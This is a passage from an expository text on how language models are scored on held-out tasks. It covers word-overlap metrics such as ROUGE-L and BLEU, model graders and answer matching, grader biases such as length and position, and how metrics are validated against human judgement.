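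Papineni and colleagues avoided some of these oddities by adding up the matches and lengths over the whole test set before computing the precisions and the penalty, so one sentence without a matching four-gram had little effect on the score. They also found that single-word matches best predicted whether human judges thought a translation had the right content, while matches of longer word sequences better predicted whether the judges thought it read fluently.

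### When a wrong label scores higher than a right answer

Many held-out tasks have answers of one to three words, and word overlap can go badly wrong on these. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, give the example of an entailment task from Super-NaturalInstructions. Its labels are "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A", and every wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one. Another task in the collection asks the model to fill in a blank, and one of its stored answers is "cucumber". Suppose a model gets the entailment item wrong but answers the other one correctly in a full sentence:

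| Reference | Output | Correct? | ROUGE-L (β = 1) | ROUGE-L, recall only | Four-gram BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B entails A | B contradicts A | No | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| cucumber | The answer is cucumber | Yes | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

For the wrong label, precision and recall are both 2/3. For the right answer, recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, which gives 2·1/(1 + 4), or 0.40. Recall alone would rank the right answer higher, but a model could then get full credit on the entailment item by listing all three labels.

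BLEU gives both outputs zero because neither has a matching four-gram, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Even the one-word answer "cucumber" would score zero, since it contains no four-grams. Some implementations avoid these zeros by smoothing the score, for example by adding a small amount to each count, but with answers this short the result depends heavily on the smoothing method.

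Doostmohammadi and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong could inflate its average this way. On the entailment task, a model that answers only with the three labels scores 2/3 plus a third of its accuracy. Random guessing therefore scores about 0.78 if the labels are balanced. A 30-point difference in accuracy between two such models shrinks to 10 points of ROUGE-L, so the task has less influence on the ranking than one with single-word labels.

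The result also depends on how the program splits text into words. The labels in the task description contain underscores, as in "B_entails_A". If the program splits only at spaces, it treats each label as one word and a wrong label scores 0, but the same label scores 0.67 if the program also splits at punctuation.

### Why one benchmark used ROUGE-L for everything

The 119 English test tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions include labeling entailment, completing word analogies, writing headlines, rewriting questions and correcting grammar. Wang and colleagues wanted one score they could average over all of them, so they used ROUGE-L, which works for any pair of texts. Exact match would have given almost no credit for headlines, and option ranking only works for tasks that have a list of options.

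For short labels, ROUGE-L often gives the same score as exact match. If the reference is "cause" and the model writes only "cause" or "effect", both metrics give 1 for "cause" and 0 for "effect". Wang and colleagues found that the two metrics correlated closely on classification tasks. They list exact match as the metric for six of the twelve test categories, but their headline results use ROUGE-L for all twelve.

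This choice causes more problems on some tasks than on others. The accepted answers to one analogy item, "cut: knife. wash: ?", are "soap", "washcloth", "detergent" and "rag", so a model that answers "sponge" scores 0. In a Swedish translation of one task, Doostmohammadi and colleagues saw models write "sannolikt" (probable) where the label was "troligt" (likely), which also scores 0. They considered ROUGE-L unreliable for title generation because no list of references could cover all the good titles.

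ROUGE-L can also give credit to outputs that the instructions forbid. In one coreference task, the model is supposed to answer "A" or "B", and the instructions include "(A)" as an example of an invalid output. A ROUGE program that drops punctuation would give "(A)" full credit whenever the correct answer is "A".

### The scores, and what copying earns

Wang and colleagues tested two baselines that need no language model. One copies the input text as its answer, and the other copies the answer of a randomly chosen solved example. At the other end of the scale, they trained a model with 11 billion parameters directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 items from each, to estimate how high a score might go. Tk-Instruct is the instruction-tuned model they built, and T5-LM is a closely related model without instruction tuning. These are the English results:

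| System | ROUGE-L | Share of the distance from 28.5 to 74.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 | – |
| Copying a solved example's answer | 28.5 | 0% |
| T5-LM (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 | 4% |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 | 8% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 | 36% |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 | 52% |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 | 73% |
| Supervised training on the test tasks | 74.3 | 100% |

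The last column isn't in the paper, but it shows how much the floor matters. A program that copies an example's answer without reading the item gets 28.5, so T5-LM's score of 30.2 doesn't show that it solved almost a third of the items. On classification tasks, this copying amounts to random guessing because Wang and colleagues balanced the labels in the test tasks. T0 is only 3.8 points above the floor, but it had done well against GPT-3 when its developers scored it by ranking listed options, so the small margin doesn't mean it had almost no ability.

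Copying an example's answer scores much higher than in English on the 35 tasks in other languages, most of which are cause-and-effect classification. It scores 50.3 on these tasks, compared with 51.3 for GPT-3 and 52.8 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's score is slightly higher than in English (52.1), but it beats copying by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.6 in English.

Copying the input earns little on average, because most answers look nothing like the input. It does well when the task is to make small changes to a text. Suppose a grammar task gives "She go to school every day by bus", and the reference is "She goes to school every day by bus". These are the scores for two possible outputs:

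- "She go to school every day by bus" matches seven of eight words in order and scores 0.88, with the error uncorrected.
- "She takes the bus to school every day" is correct English but matches only five words in order and scores 0.63.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, ROUGE-L may be a poor measure for rewriting and error correction. The problem is worse when the instruction asks for large changes. One task in the collection asks the model to paraphrase a question with as many changes in wording as possible. A model that leaves the question nearly unchanged has not followed the instruction, but its output may still share more words with the reference than a heavily reworded paraphrase does.

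Averaging the baseline scores across tasks hides these differences, so it's better to compare a model's score on each task with the better copying baseline for that task. Wang and colleagues did this for a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model. It beat the better baseline on most tasks, so at least for that model, the gains didn't come only from copying.

### Ability or answer style

Tk-Instruct has a sixteenth of InstructGPT's parameters but scored 9.9 points higher. It may have been better at unfamiliar tasks, or its answers may have looked more like the benchmark's reference answers.

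Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 items per task, or 2,380 items in total. Even if the item scores varied as much as possible, the standard error of the average would be about one point.

Answer style is a more serious possibility. Tk-Instruct was trained on other tasks from the same collection, which mostly have short answers, and its training prompts had the same layout as the test prompts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and people may prefer a full sentence to a bare label. Under ROUGE-L, a model that writes "The answer is cucumber" instead of "cucumber" loses 60 points on that item. If InstructGPT did this on about one item in six, that alone would account for the whole 9.9-point gap.

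That calculation is hypothetical, and the two solved examples in every prompt should have made such replies less common. But a large effect is plausible, given how much ROUGE scores rose in Faysse and colleagues' experiment.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments show that a familiar prompt layout also matters. They trained several 3-billion-parameter models, each on a different layout, and tested them on all the layouts. These are some of the ROUGE-L scores:

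| Layout in training | Tested with definition only | Tested with two examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained only on examples scored 49.3 when the prompt contained examples and 22.4 on the same tasks when it contained a definition instead. Some of this 27-point drop is a real weakness, because a model never trained on definitions may not be able to use them. But given its score with examples, the 22.4 doesn't show that the model couldn't do the tasks. Like T0, InstructGPT may have lost some points because the style of prompt was unfamiliar.

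The evidence also suggests that style doesn't fully explain Tk-Instruct's lead. It led in all twelve categories, including headlines and other longer texts, where a few extra words lower the score much less than they do on a one-word label. Human judges' ratings also broadly followed the ROUGE-L scores.

The lead therefore probably reflects both. It is good evidence that Tk-Instruct was better at producing the short answers this benchmark asks for, which is useful to someone who needs database labels, but much weaker evidence that it understood new tasks better than InstructGPT. Rescoring the saved outputs with a rule that ignores extra words would help separate the two explanations. Doostmohammadi and colleagues later re-examined ROUGE-L on 20 of the English tasks, but they used models based on LLaMA 2 and GPT-SW3, so their results are about the metric, not this lead.

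### Translation and summarisation

In 2021, Wei and colleagues used BLEU to score FLAN, an instruction-tuned model, on translation, a task type they had held out from tuning. They tested French, German and Romanian, each to and from English. Without solved examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 in all six directions, though GPT-3 did better in most of them when its prompt contained 64 examples. Wei and colleagues used ROUGE for tasks that turn structured data into sentences.

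The same results show that a model can get a low BLEU score even when it is able to translate. From French to English, the pretrained model behind FLAN scored 7.2 without examples and 34.7 with five, while FLAN scored 35.5 without any. Five sentence pairs can't have taught the model French, so it could evidently translate already, and without examples it probably often wrote something other than a translation. Most of the apparent gain from instruction tuning in this direction therefore came from getting the model to attempt a translation.

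In English-to-Romanian translation, five examples raised the pretrained model's BLEU score from 3.5 to 22.9, well above FLAN's 16.7 without examples. FLAN's advantage in that direction disappears once the pretrained model's prompt includes examples of the expected output.

Software documentation still presents both scores for their original purposes. Google Cloud explains BLEU to users of its translation service, and its sample material on summarisation covers the LCS calculation behind ROUGE-L, though this doesn't show how much evaluators rely on either score. Both scores suit translations and summaries better than one-word labels, because a few extra words matter little in a longer text. Implementations also differ. Google Cloud describes BLEU as case-sensitive, so "The" doesn't match "the", and an evaluator who lowercases both texts first can get a higher score for the same translation.

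## Grading by another language model

An evaluator can also use a language model to grade answers. A model grader can accept "The answer is cucumber" when the reference is "cucumber", although ROUGE-L gives this correct answer only 0.40. It can even accept an answer that shares no words with the reference. But model graders also make errors, and the number of errors depends heavily on the grading prompt.

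### Three grading procedures

Suppose the question is "What kind of animal did the Soviet Union send into orbit in November 1957?" and the reference answer is "a dog". A model outputs "Laika, a mongrel from the streets of Moscow." Exact match and token F1 both score this output 0.

The evaluator could show a grader only the question and the reply:

> Read the question and the response. Is the response correct? Output 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

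The grader then has to recall the answer or work it out. If the model had replied "a monkey", a grader that lacked this historical fact might have accepted it.

In answer matching, the grader also gets the reference answer, and it decides only whether the two answers mean the same, given the question:

> Read the question, the reference answer and the response. Does the response give the same answer as the reference? It may add detail but must leave nothing out. Output 1 or 0.

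The grader must be given the question because "Laika" and "a dog" don't generally mean the same thing, though they are equivalent answers here. Rejecting "a monkey" requires no knowledge of spaceflight.

In preference grading, the grader gets two replies and picks one:

> Read the instruction and responses A and B. Which response is better? Output A or B.

Grading by another language model works for letters, stories and other tasks with no single right answer. The result is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. A win rate is only relative, since one reply still wins when both are bad.

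Researchers often use "LLM-as-a-judge" for all three procedures, so the term alone doesn't tell a reader whether the grader had a reference answer.

### Scoring in context and assigning a label

In the ferry example, the question was whether a cancelled sailing implies that nobody reached the island, and the permitted answers were "yes", "maybe" and "no". Suppose the model replies, "Probably, but someone may have flown." If the grader has to assign one of these labels, either "yes" or "maybe" is defensible. A grader that scores the reply in context uses the question and the whole reply, and isn't limited to the three labels. It can give credit for the mention of flying, which shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

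A grader can assign a label without knowing the right answer, and people can easily check the result. But labeling fails when a reply fits no label, such as one that contradicts a false premise in the question. Scoring in context can handle such replies, though it leaves more to the grader's discretion.

A grading model's discretion can make scores less repeatable. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran four graders twice on the same answers to factual questions. Verdicts such as "partial" and "cannot judge" changed most often between runs, while verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" were far more stable. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so excluding them from the total would mostly discard correct answers.

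### The comparison on mathematics problems

The best evidence for answer matching comes from Chandak and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on guessing the right option without seeing the question. They included model graders in their comparison on hard MATH problems, where multiple choice and cloze prompts agreed poorly with Math-Verify, the reference standard.

They used Scott's pi because the plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the standard 70% of the time. Scott's pi subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and *p* and *q* are the shares of answers that the grader and the standard accept, then

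$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

For the grader that accepts everything, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.7, so $P_e$ is 0.745 and pi is -0.18. Suppose another grader accepts 65 of the 70 correct answers and 5 of the 30 wrong ones. It agrees with the standard on 90 answers, $P_e$ is 0.58, and pi is 0.76.

These are the results on MATH:

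| Scoring method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option checked separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze prompt | 0.07 |

Giving DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer raised its agreement from 0.72 to 0.98. A model about 1/400 the size did almost as well when given the reference too.

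In the fourth method, the tested model sees one option at a time and scores a point only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but pi was only 0.43. The two methods often gave credit for different problems, and the differences cancelled out in the average.

A grader without a reference answer has to solve much of the problem itself. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models of several sizes were about as accurate at checking options one by one as at producing answers. A reference answer usually removes that work, but comparing a response with it is sometimes harder than checking the response directly. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is easy, but deciding whether the drawing has the same structure as a reference drawing can be much harder.

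The MATH comparison covers only one model's answers, and its standard is a program that sometimes rejects correct answers. A rule-based checker can also often grade mathematics answers. Answer matching is more useful for answers in words, which need human graders as the standard.

### Human grading on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

Chandak and colleagues graded free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered a different 200 questions from MMLU-Pro and every question in GPQA-Diamond, which gave 792 GPQA-Diamond answers.

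Two of the researchers graded each answer independently, with web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question. They also rated whether each question made sense without its options and had only one correct answer. The final comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered suitable.

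On both datasets, recent models that had the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models without the reference agreed with the humans clearly less, and multiple-choice scoring agreed with them less still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were answers they accepted and the humans rejected. Doostmohammadi and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 was much less reliable at grading instruction tasks when it had no reference answers.

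The design favours answer matching, though. The questions required expertise that the human graders often lacked, so they too graded by comparing each answer with the reference. They also followed nearly the same rules as the matching prompt: a number had to be within 1% of the reference, and an answer could add detail but not omit any. The experiment therefore shows that a recent model can apply these rules about as well as a person. It provides little evidence about what happens when the reference is wrong, because the human graders would usually have made the same mistake as the model.

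### What happened to the rankings

Chandak and colleagues then ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching on the filtered questions. Under answer matching, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Some of these changes were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the commercial models gained because their developers optimise them for chat, which is plausible but untested.

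Removing the answer options probably caused most of the changes in ranking, rather than some quirk of the grader. When Chandak and colleagues graded with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B in turn, a few models changed places, but none of the changes were significant. They also saw no sign that these graders favoured their own answers.

Without answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%. Guessing explains part of the fall, since blind guesses among four options on the questions a model couldn't otherwise answer would raise its score from 60% to 70%. Options can also help a model that isn't guessing, for example by revealing a mistake.

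The filtering limits how far these results apply. Chandak and colleagues used an automatic filter to cut about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions to 5,500, and human graders then removed more. GPQA-Diamond lost about a third of its questions. The remaining MMLU-Pro questions included far fewer from law, psychology and history, where several answers are often defensible. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro but not on the filtered set, so the choice of questions also affects the ranking.

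Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could exploit the grader. Their grading prompt lets a response include additional correct answers, so a model might score higher by listing several candidates if the grader misses the wrong ones. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

With most grader models, testing the 17 models by answer matching cost no more than testing them by multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when given answer options, often solving the problem first and then starting again if their answer wasn't listed.

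### When the reference is incomplete

Feng and colleagues used a stricter standard, in which annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. The annotators could therefore accept a correct answer that was missing from the dataset's references.

In a pilot with 141 answers, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A rule that accepted any answer containing a reference answer wrongly rejected 19 and wrongly accepted 2. On a larger set of 624 answers, which included answers from the pilot, a language model grader that was given the reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference answers were incomplete.

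Reference answers can also go out of date. In one example, the grader rejected a correct answer because it didn't match the old references. Errors like this could put newer models at a disadvantage if they have learned facts more recent than the references.

Their remedy, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and checks any other answer against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer can't influence which facts are retrieved. On new answers, FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 19.8% for a yes/no grader that had only the references. But it gave wrong answers 7.3% of full credit, compared with 2.7% for the yes/no grader. FactForm is a better grader overall, but an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid crediting wrong answers might still choose the yes/no grader.

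A test on legal questions also found that a model grader rejected too many correct answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8%, often as too vague, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Scott's pi for these figures is 0.74. Because nearly all the errors were wrongful rejections, GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the model grader and 72.0% with the human raters. A model that gave more detailed answers might lose much less credit.

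### How Humanity's Last Exam is graded

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, uses answer matching. About 24% of its questions are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers, such as a number or a name. The tested model gives an explanation, an answer and its confidence as a percentage.

The grader receives the question, the whole response and the reference answer. The prompt that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, published asks it to fill in four fields:

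1. the final answer, copied from the response, or "None" if there isn't one
2. an explanation of any meaningful difference between that answer and the reference
3. "yes" or "no" for whether the two match, allowing a small margin for numbers
4. the confidence that the tested model gave

The prompt also includes an instruction for the grader not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The first field replaces the parser and the third replaces exact match, so one model call both extracts the answer and checks it.

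Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. Its developers warn that a different grader or prompt could change the result in borderline cases, such as how precise a numerical answer must be. Such cases could easily affect the order of closely matched models. The models in second and fourth place scored 46.50% and 46.12%, a gap of about ten questions. Scale Labs treats gaps this small as ties.

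The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of HLE with 1,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company uses the official grading prompt with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. The set includes 272 questions with images, which models that can't process images must answer from the text alone. A score on HLE-Diamond is therefore not comparable with one on the full HLE, even if the graders agree perfectly.

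Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its HLE grader from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. These small changes are reassuring about the index, but they don't show how much HLE scores changed, because HLE was only one part of the index and the same update replaced the graders of two other tests and revised a third.

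A separate check of HLE grading also found high agreement between model and human verdicts. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a DeepSeek model compared short answers with the HLE references, and one of the researchers reviewed 127 of its verdicts. Three answers were too ambiguous to label, and the researcher agreed with the model on 120 of the other 124.

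The reference answers may be a bigger problem. Phan and colleagues estimate the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. If a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect grader will reject the right answer and accept one that repeats the question author's mistake.

### Graders that agree with each other

One way to check a grader is to repeat the grading with a second model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, used Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders. Both had the verified answer and a worked solution, and neither was among the models tested. They agreed on almost all of about 2,600 responses, and the study's main effect was the same size with either grader.

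Agreement between graders is weaker evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one automatic grader was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models matched the wrong answer in 73 of them. These were the grader's most confident errors, which other models may be unusually likely to make too, so the figure doesn't apply to errors in general. But across all 92 errors that a grader made on a set of medical conversations, the three models' verdicts repeated the error 55.8% of the time, about twice the baseline of 27.5%.

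Adding more graders may not make the marks much more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked answers to 771 university exam questions without seeing reference solutions. On average, Claude was off by 20.2% of the available marks, and a committee of models was off by 21.6%.

The same study is also evidence that graders can be useful without reference answers. Claude's marks had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human marks, so it put the answers in roughly the same order as the human graders did. That may be enough to compare two groups of students but not to decide who passes.

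A grader that ranks answers well can still be far too harsh or too generous. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found pairs of essay graders that correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated scores from one grader made the scores more stable but no more accurate. If an evaluator uses a single harsh grader for every model, the ranking may not change. But an upgrade within one family of graders shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so a model tested after an upgrade could rank above one tested before it without being better. The study recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays to detect such shifts.

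Testing a grader on human-written answers may not show how well it grades model-written ones. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, examined whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader. When compared with one expert's grades, the model passed a statistical test for replacing a human on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by models. Its correlation with human grades for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 on the human-written solutions to 0.62 on the model-written ones. The sample of human graders was very small, so these results are tentative.

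### Length, position and self-preference

Preference graders have no reference answer to check replies against, so features that have little to do with quality can influence their judgements. Length is the best studied of these features. AlpacaEval, a test of 805 everyday instructions, compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. When GPT-4 is the grader, it tends to favour longer replies, so a developer can raise a model's win rate by making it write more.

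*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the evaluator fits a logistic regression that predicts the grader's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In outline, if *P* is the probability that the grader prefers model *m* to the baseline on instruction *x*, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_m + b_m d + c_{m,x}.$$

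Here *d* is the difference in length on a suitable scale, $a_m$ reflects the model's general strength, $b_m$ reflects the effect of length, and $c_{m,x}$ reflects the effect of the instruction. The evaluator then sets *d* to zero to estimate the grader's choice for replies of equal length, and averages the estimates over the instructions.

Suppose $a_m$ is 0.1, $b_m$ is 0.5, and the instruction has no effect. When *d* is 1, the model has a 64.6% chance of winning. Setting *d* to zero lowers that chance to 52.5%, so most of the apparent lead came from length. RainbowPO reports that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

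The correction needs both long and short replies from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If *d* is always 1 in the example, the evaluator observes only the sum of $a_m$ and $b_m$, which is 0.6. Attributing all of it to strength gives a corrected win rate of 64.6%, and attributing all of it to length gives 50%. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem. The method can also overcorrect when a reply is longer because it contains something useful.

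A grader may also favour a reply because it comes first or second. AlpacaEval randomises the order by default, which stops one model from always having the better position but doesn't remove the errors. Suppose a grader picks the better reply in 70% of comparisons and the first reply in the other 30%, regardless of quality. A model that is better on 80% of instructions then gets a win rate of only 71% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). An evaluator can detect the problem by running every comparison in both orders and counting a tie when the verdict changes.

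Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own replies or those of related models. A grader might score a reply higher because its style is similar to the grader's own, or because it makes an argument the grader would have made. For its comparisons of professional work, Artificial Analysis uses three graders, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and draws one for each comparison. If each grader favours its own family equally, the three families gain about the same amount, but a model from a fourth company would still be at a disadvantage.

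### Preference scores against task benchmarks

Even an unbiased preference score may disagree with a test of knowledge or reasoning. Two studies showed this in 2023, when many developers were training small open models on the outputs of commercial ones.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated the models' replies as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks with checkable answers, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style much better than its factual accuracy. Replacing a model grader with human raters like these would not keep style from being mistaken for accuracy.

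*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on twelve instruction datasets. The researchers used benchmarks to test knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills, and collected preferences from GPT-4 and from people. No single dataset was best for everything, and neither GPT-4's preferences nor people's reflected the differences in the benchmark results. GPT-4 also tended to prefer models whose replies contained more distinct tokens, which usually means longer replies.

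Preference scores still have some value despite these results. A benchmark can miss qualities that matter to users, such as clarity, and AlpacaEval's instructions are very different from exam questions. But a high win rate is poor evidence that instruction tuning has improved a model's performance on a held-out task with a right answer.

The choice of test can also change which training method looks best. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, varying the weight that training gave to errors in predicting the prompt and the response. The best weight for the prompt averaged 0.17 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks scored by exact match, and 0.36 on AlpacaEval.

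The best prompt weight differed between benchmarks, but not simply by type of grading. It was 0.23 on MT-Bench, where a model grader rates conversations from 1 to 10, and 0.28 on MMLU, which Chatterjee and colleagues scored by exact match. It was highest, at 0.48, on IFEval, where a program checks the responses. The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from the grading.

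## Checking a metric against human judgement

Researchers usually defend an automatic metric by showing that it agrees with human ratings, and they can measure this agreement at two levels. Item-level agreement compares the metric with human ratings on single outputs. System-level agreement compares each model's average metric score with its average human rating over all items. A metric can agree almost perfectly with human ratings at the system level and still score many single outputs wrongly, so the claim that it "correlates with human judgement" is hard to interpret unless researchers state the level.

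### Single outputs and whole models

*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) measured how well metrics agree with human judgement across models and across single answers, using the same set of answers for both. Models answered short questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and native speakers marked each answer as correct or incorrect. On the text questions, ROUGE-L correlated with the human marks at 0.83 across models but only 0.48 across single answers. For a Llama 3.3 70B grader that had the reference answers, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.79. The two levels use different correlation statistics, and the researchers compared only a handful of text models, so the exact gaps mean little.

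Such a gap can arise because opposite errors mostly cancel out in the average. Out of every 100 answers, the grader accepted about 5 that people had rejected and rejected about 4 that people had accepted. It was wrong on about 9 answers, but its average was only one point too high, at 34% correct instead of 33%.

More generally, let $\bar h_i$ be model *i*'s average human rating, $b_i$ the metric's average bias on that model's outputs, and $\bar e_i$ the average of the random errors. The metric's average score is then

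$$\bar m_i = \bar h_i + b_i + \bar e_i.$$

If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.4 on single items, their average over 2,000 items has a standard deviation of only 0.009. Adding items does not reduce the bias $b_i$, however. A bias that is the same for every model leaves the order unchanged. But if a metric's bias lowers the score of a model that answers in full sentences by 5 points and does not affect a model that answers in single words, the 5-point difference will remain even with a million items.

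Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much of a metric's error in comparing systems is bias. BLEU disagreed with human ratings about which of two translation systems was better in 14.1% of 1,324 pairs, and bias accounted for 12.7 percentage points of that. A version of ROUGE disagreed with human ratings in 29.6% of 136 pairs of summarisation systems, almost entirely because of bias. Larger test sets would hardly have reduced the disagreement in either case, because they don't remove bias.

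Wei and Jia treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy, so a metric with a small bias can be more accurate than a small human study. In one translation contest, the human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about a pair of systems, and a second human evaluation supported the metrics.

### When an imperfect grader still ranks correctly

Suppose every answer is right or wrong, and a grader accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with accuracy *a* then gets an average score of

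$$f + (t - f)\,a,$$

which rises with *a* as long as *t* is larger than *f*. With enough items, this grader ranks the models perfectly despite its errors.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that a grader that behaves the same way towards every model is enough to recover the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. For example, suppose a grader using a scale from 1 to 3 is right about every 1 and 3 but rates every 2 as a 3. Model A's answers all deserve a 2. Of model B's answers, 60% deserve a 3 and 40% deserve a 1, for an average of 2.2. B is better on average, but the grader gives A an average of 3.0 and B an average of 2.2.

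Even with two levels, the guarantee fails if the grader is stricter with one model's style than with another's. Faysse and colleagues' experiment on answer formats suggests this is a real risk for strict metrics.

### Why a correlation of 0.998 doesn't settle close cases

Wang and colleagues checked ROUGE-L against human judgement for Super-NaturalInstructions. They showed crowd workers a system's output beside the reference answer and credited the output if a worker considered it at least as good. Across several systems, each system's share of credited outputs had a Pearson correlation of 0.998 with its ROUGE-L score.

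This is good evidence that ROUGE-L can tell weak systems from strong ones on this mix of tasks. But the systems in their English results were very far apart, with scores from 14.2 to 74.3, and large gaps dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose five models have these scores:

| Model | Human score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 45 |
| D | 80 | 61 |
| E | 82 | 60 |

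The correlation is 0.999, yet ROUGE-L puts the two best models in the wrong order.

The human scores were also too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. Workers judged ten outputs from each of 60 tasks, or 600 per model, with one worker per output. They gave Tk-Instruct credit for 77% of its outputs, with a standard error of about 1.7 points if the judgements are independent. For a single task, ten judgements can have a standard error of 16 points. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence of whether ROUGE-L works on a particular task, and Wang and colleagues recommend ROUGE-L only as a proxy for overall performance.

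A few very bad systems can be enough to produce a high correlation between a metric and human judgement. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), BLEU's correlation with human ratings of English-to-Kazakh translation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the researchers removed the outliers. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), adding systems of widely varying quality also raises the correlation in tests of search engines, even if the grader can't tell the best ones apart.

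Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested how well ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, agrees with human ratings when two systems have similar scores. They found that new systems in recent summarisation papers beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. Over all pairs of systems, Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other. Over pairs at most 0.5 points apart, it was 0.08 and 0.0, about what random ranking would give.

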